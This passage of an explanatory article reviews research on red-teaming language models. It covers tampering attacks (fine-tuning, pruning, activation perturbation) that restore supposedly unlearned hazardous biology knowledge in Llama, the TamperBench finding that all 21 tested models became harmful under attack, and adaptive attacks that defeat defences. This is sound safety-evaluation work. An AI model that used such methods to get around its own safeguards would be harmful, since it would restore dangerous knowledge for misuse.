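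They next tried to restore the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt. The other six were model tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal activity. These included disturbing the activations, pruning, and fine-tuning (further training) on either harmless text or biology papers. The measure was accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous knowledge, on which guessing earns 25%. The table shows the original model and, for four of the methods, the best version. The last column is a score for long written answers before any attack.

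| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Writing (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning brought back most of the knowledge that seemed almost gone when representation rerouting was tested only with prompts. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. One step is far too little to teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. TAR resisted best, but its model could barely write, so it had little ability left to recover.

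Che and colleagues then made a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and used principal component analysis to see how few underlying scores could reproduce it. Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three would have explained only about 27% (3 out of 11), so many of the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses.

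The 89% probably overstates how much the attacks have in common. The calculation did not put the attacks' results on the same scale, so the attacks with the most variable results count most. The first component mainly separated fine-tuning on biology from everything else. The 65 models are also far from independent, since all but one are successive versions from eight training runs.

The success of the prompt attacks correlated with the success of several kinds of tampering: pruning, disturbing the activations, and fine-tuning on harmless text. Adding tampering results to prompt results modestly improved predictions of how successful the worst prompt attack would be. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83, so the share of the variation explained rose from 59% to 69%.

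Fine-tuning on biology was useful in a different way, as a cautious estimate of what a prompt attack might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also tried a private attack that most of the team couldn't access, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The private attack's correlations with other kinds of tampering were weaker, although it still correlated with pruning and harmless fine-tuning.

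However, an estimate that is nearly always high enough is easy to produce. No prompt attack got above 39% on the best version from any of the eight methods, so assuming that each model could regain the original 70% would have been just as safe. Fine-tuning results are more useful for telling models apart, and here they mostly show that none of the methods that preserved a model's general ability had removed the knowledge.

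A second experiment tested nine published versions of Llama, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than the prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the success of prompt attacks and the success of tampering. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs.

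### Testing beyond the expected stress

Engineers routinely test structures under more stress than they expect in use. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk by Casper (2024), gives the example of a building designed for five times its maximum load. The margin allows for whatever the designers failed to foresee. Language models need a similar margin because nobody can test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave.

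The analogy is imperfect because load is a single quantity. A beam that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 10, but a model that survives fine-tuning could still fail on some prompt. The first-layer equation partly supports the argument because a weight change can reproduce any change to a single input. A perfect search through all sufficiently large weight changes would therefore find every failure that changing that input could cause. Real tampering attacks search for something else and can miss failures, as fine-tuning did on one model in the main experiment and five models in the test with the private attack.

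The developer of a closed model could reasonably object that users can't alter the weights, so a failure under tampering may not be one that users could cause. For the model with representation rerouting, prompts raised accuracy to 28% and fine-tuning raised it to 66%. A future prompt might also reach 66%, or perhaps no prompt can. If none can, a developer who withholds the model because of the 66% result gives up its benefits needlessly.

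But the objection doesn't apply to every closed model, because some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and weights can leak. Even when neither is a concern, the tampering result shows that the model still has the knowledge and is safe only as long as nobody finds a prompt that elicits it. That is a reason to search harder for such a prompt, and perhaps to add safeguards outside the model. Che and colleagues studied only versions of one 8-billion-weight model, so we don't know how well tampering predicts the success of prompt attacks on other models.

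The objection does not hold for open models, because anyone can download the weights and change them. Developers have not always tested for this. According to Che and colleagues, Meta did not report any tampering tests in its safety evaluations of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared more open models than earlier work and used stronger tampering tests. It tried nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For each combination of model and attack, it searched over 40 trial settings and kept the most harmful result. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model answers harmful requests more fully, specifically and convincingly.

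Every model, including the defended ones, scored above 0.74 under its most severe attack. That attack was usually a form of fine-tuning that combines harmful examples with techniques from prompt attacks. Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect on resistance. In one of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, the versions with additional training after the basic stage were more resistant than the basic versions, and in the other they were less resistant.

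Results counted only if the tampered model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Without this condition, some tampered models looked very harmful because they complied with every request, even though they had lost much of the ability that would make their answers dangerous. The check uses only 560 questions, so it is somewhat noisy. For a model that scores 40%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points and the permitted loss is 4, so some of the selected models may have lost more than the limit. This noise is unlikely to explain the high scores of all 21 models.

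### Attacks adapted to the defence

Many defences have passed their developers' tests and then failed against someone who studied how they worked. A well-known example is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2016. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces. On one network, it cut the success rate of an existing attack from about 95% to below 0.5%. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner showed that the adversarial examples still existed. Distillation had made the gradients so small that the computer often rounded them to zero, so the old attacks could not use them to work out how to change the image. Carlini and Wagner rewrote the attack to use the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities, and it succeeded every time.

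A test with a fixed attack can show that a defence stops that attack, but not that the network has become harder to fool. To test that, the tester has to know the defence, change the attack to get around it, and keep strengthening the attack until more effort finds no more failures. Even then, someone may later find a better attack.

Defences against tampering have the same problem. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other teams tested the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

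Reusing old adversarial examples can also mislead researchers who aren't testing a defence. Two earlier teams looked for a link between flat weights and adversarial robustness and found none. According to Wu and colleagues, the teams missed it because they prepared the adversarial images once, on the original network, and reused them after changing its weights. The images were less effective against the changed network, so the teams severely underestimated its loss. When Wu and colleagues made new images for each changed network, they found the link.

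### What a random damage test can establish

Random damage can't adapt to a model or its defences. If 1,000 independent random trials produce no failures, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such trials would fail. That helps in judging the risk from stray hardware faults, but it doesn't limit how often an attacker could succeed, because an attacker needs only one failure and can search for it. A single well-chosen bit flip can ruin the language model OPT-125M, yet the model would almost certainly pass all 1,000 trials if each flipped one random bit.

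A failure under random damage is more informative than a pass. If random changes of a certain size break a model, an attacker who can make changes of that size can break it too. Random tests therefore give a lower bound on the worst-case harm, usually a very loose one.

Tests that use random damage are an unreliable way to choose the model that will best resist an attacker, because the ranking can reverse when someone chooses the damage. The ranking reversed in this way between image classifiers that had memorised their training images and classifiers that had not. Random noise is also an unreliable way to rule out hidden abilities, since a model that doesn't improve under noise may still have one that a little training would reveal.

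Part of the testing therefore has to be a deliberate search for weaknesses, which need not take much computation. The tampering attacks that Che and colleagues used took less computation than the leading prompt attacks, and the search for critical neurons needed only a tiny fraction of the trials that random deletion would need.
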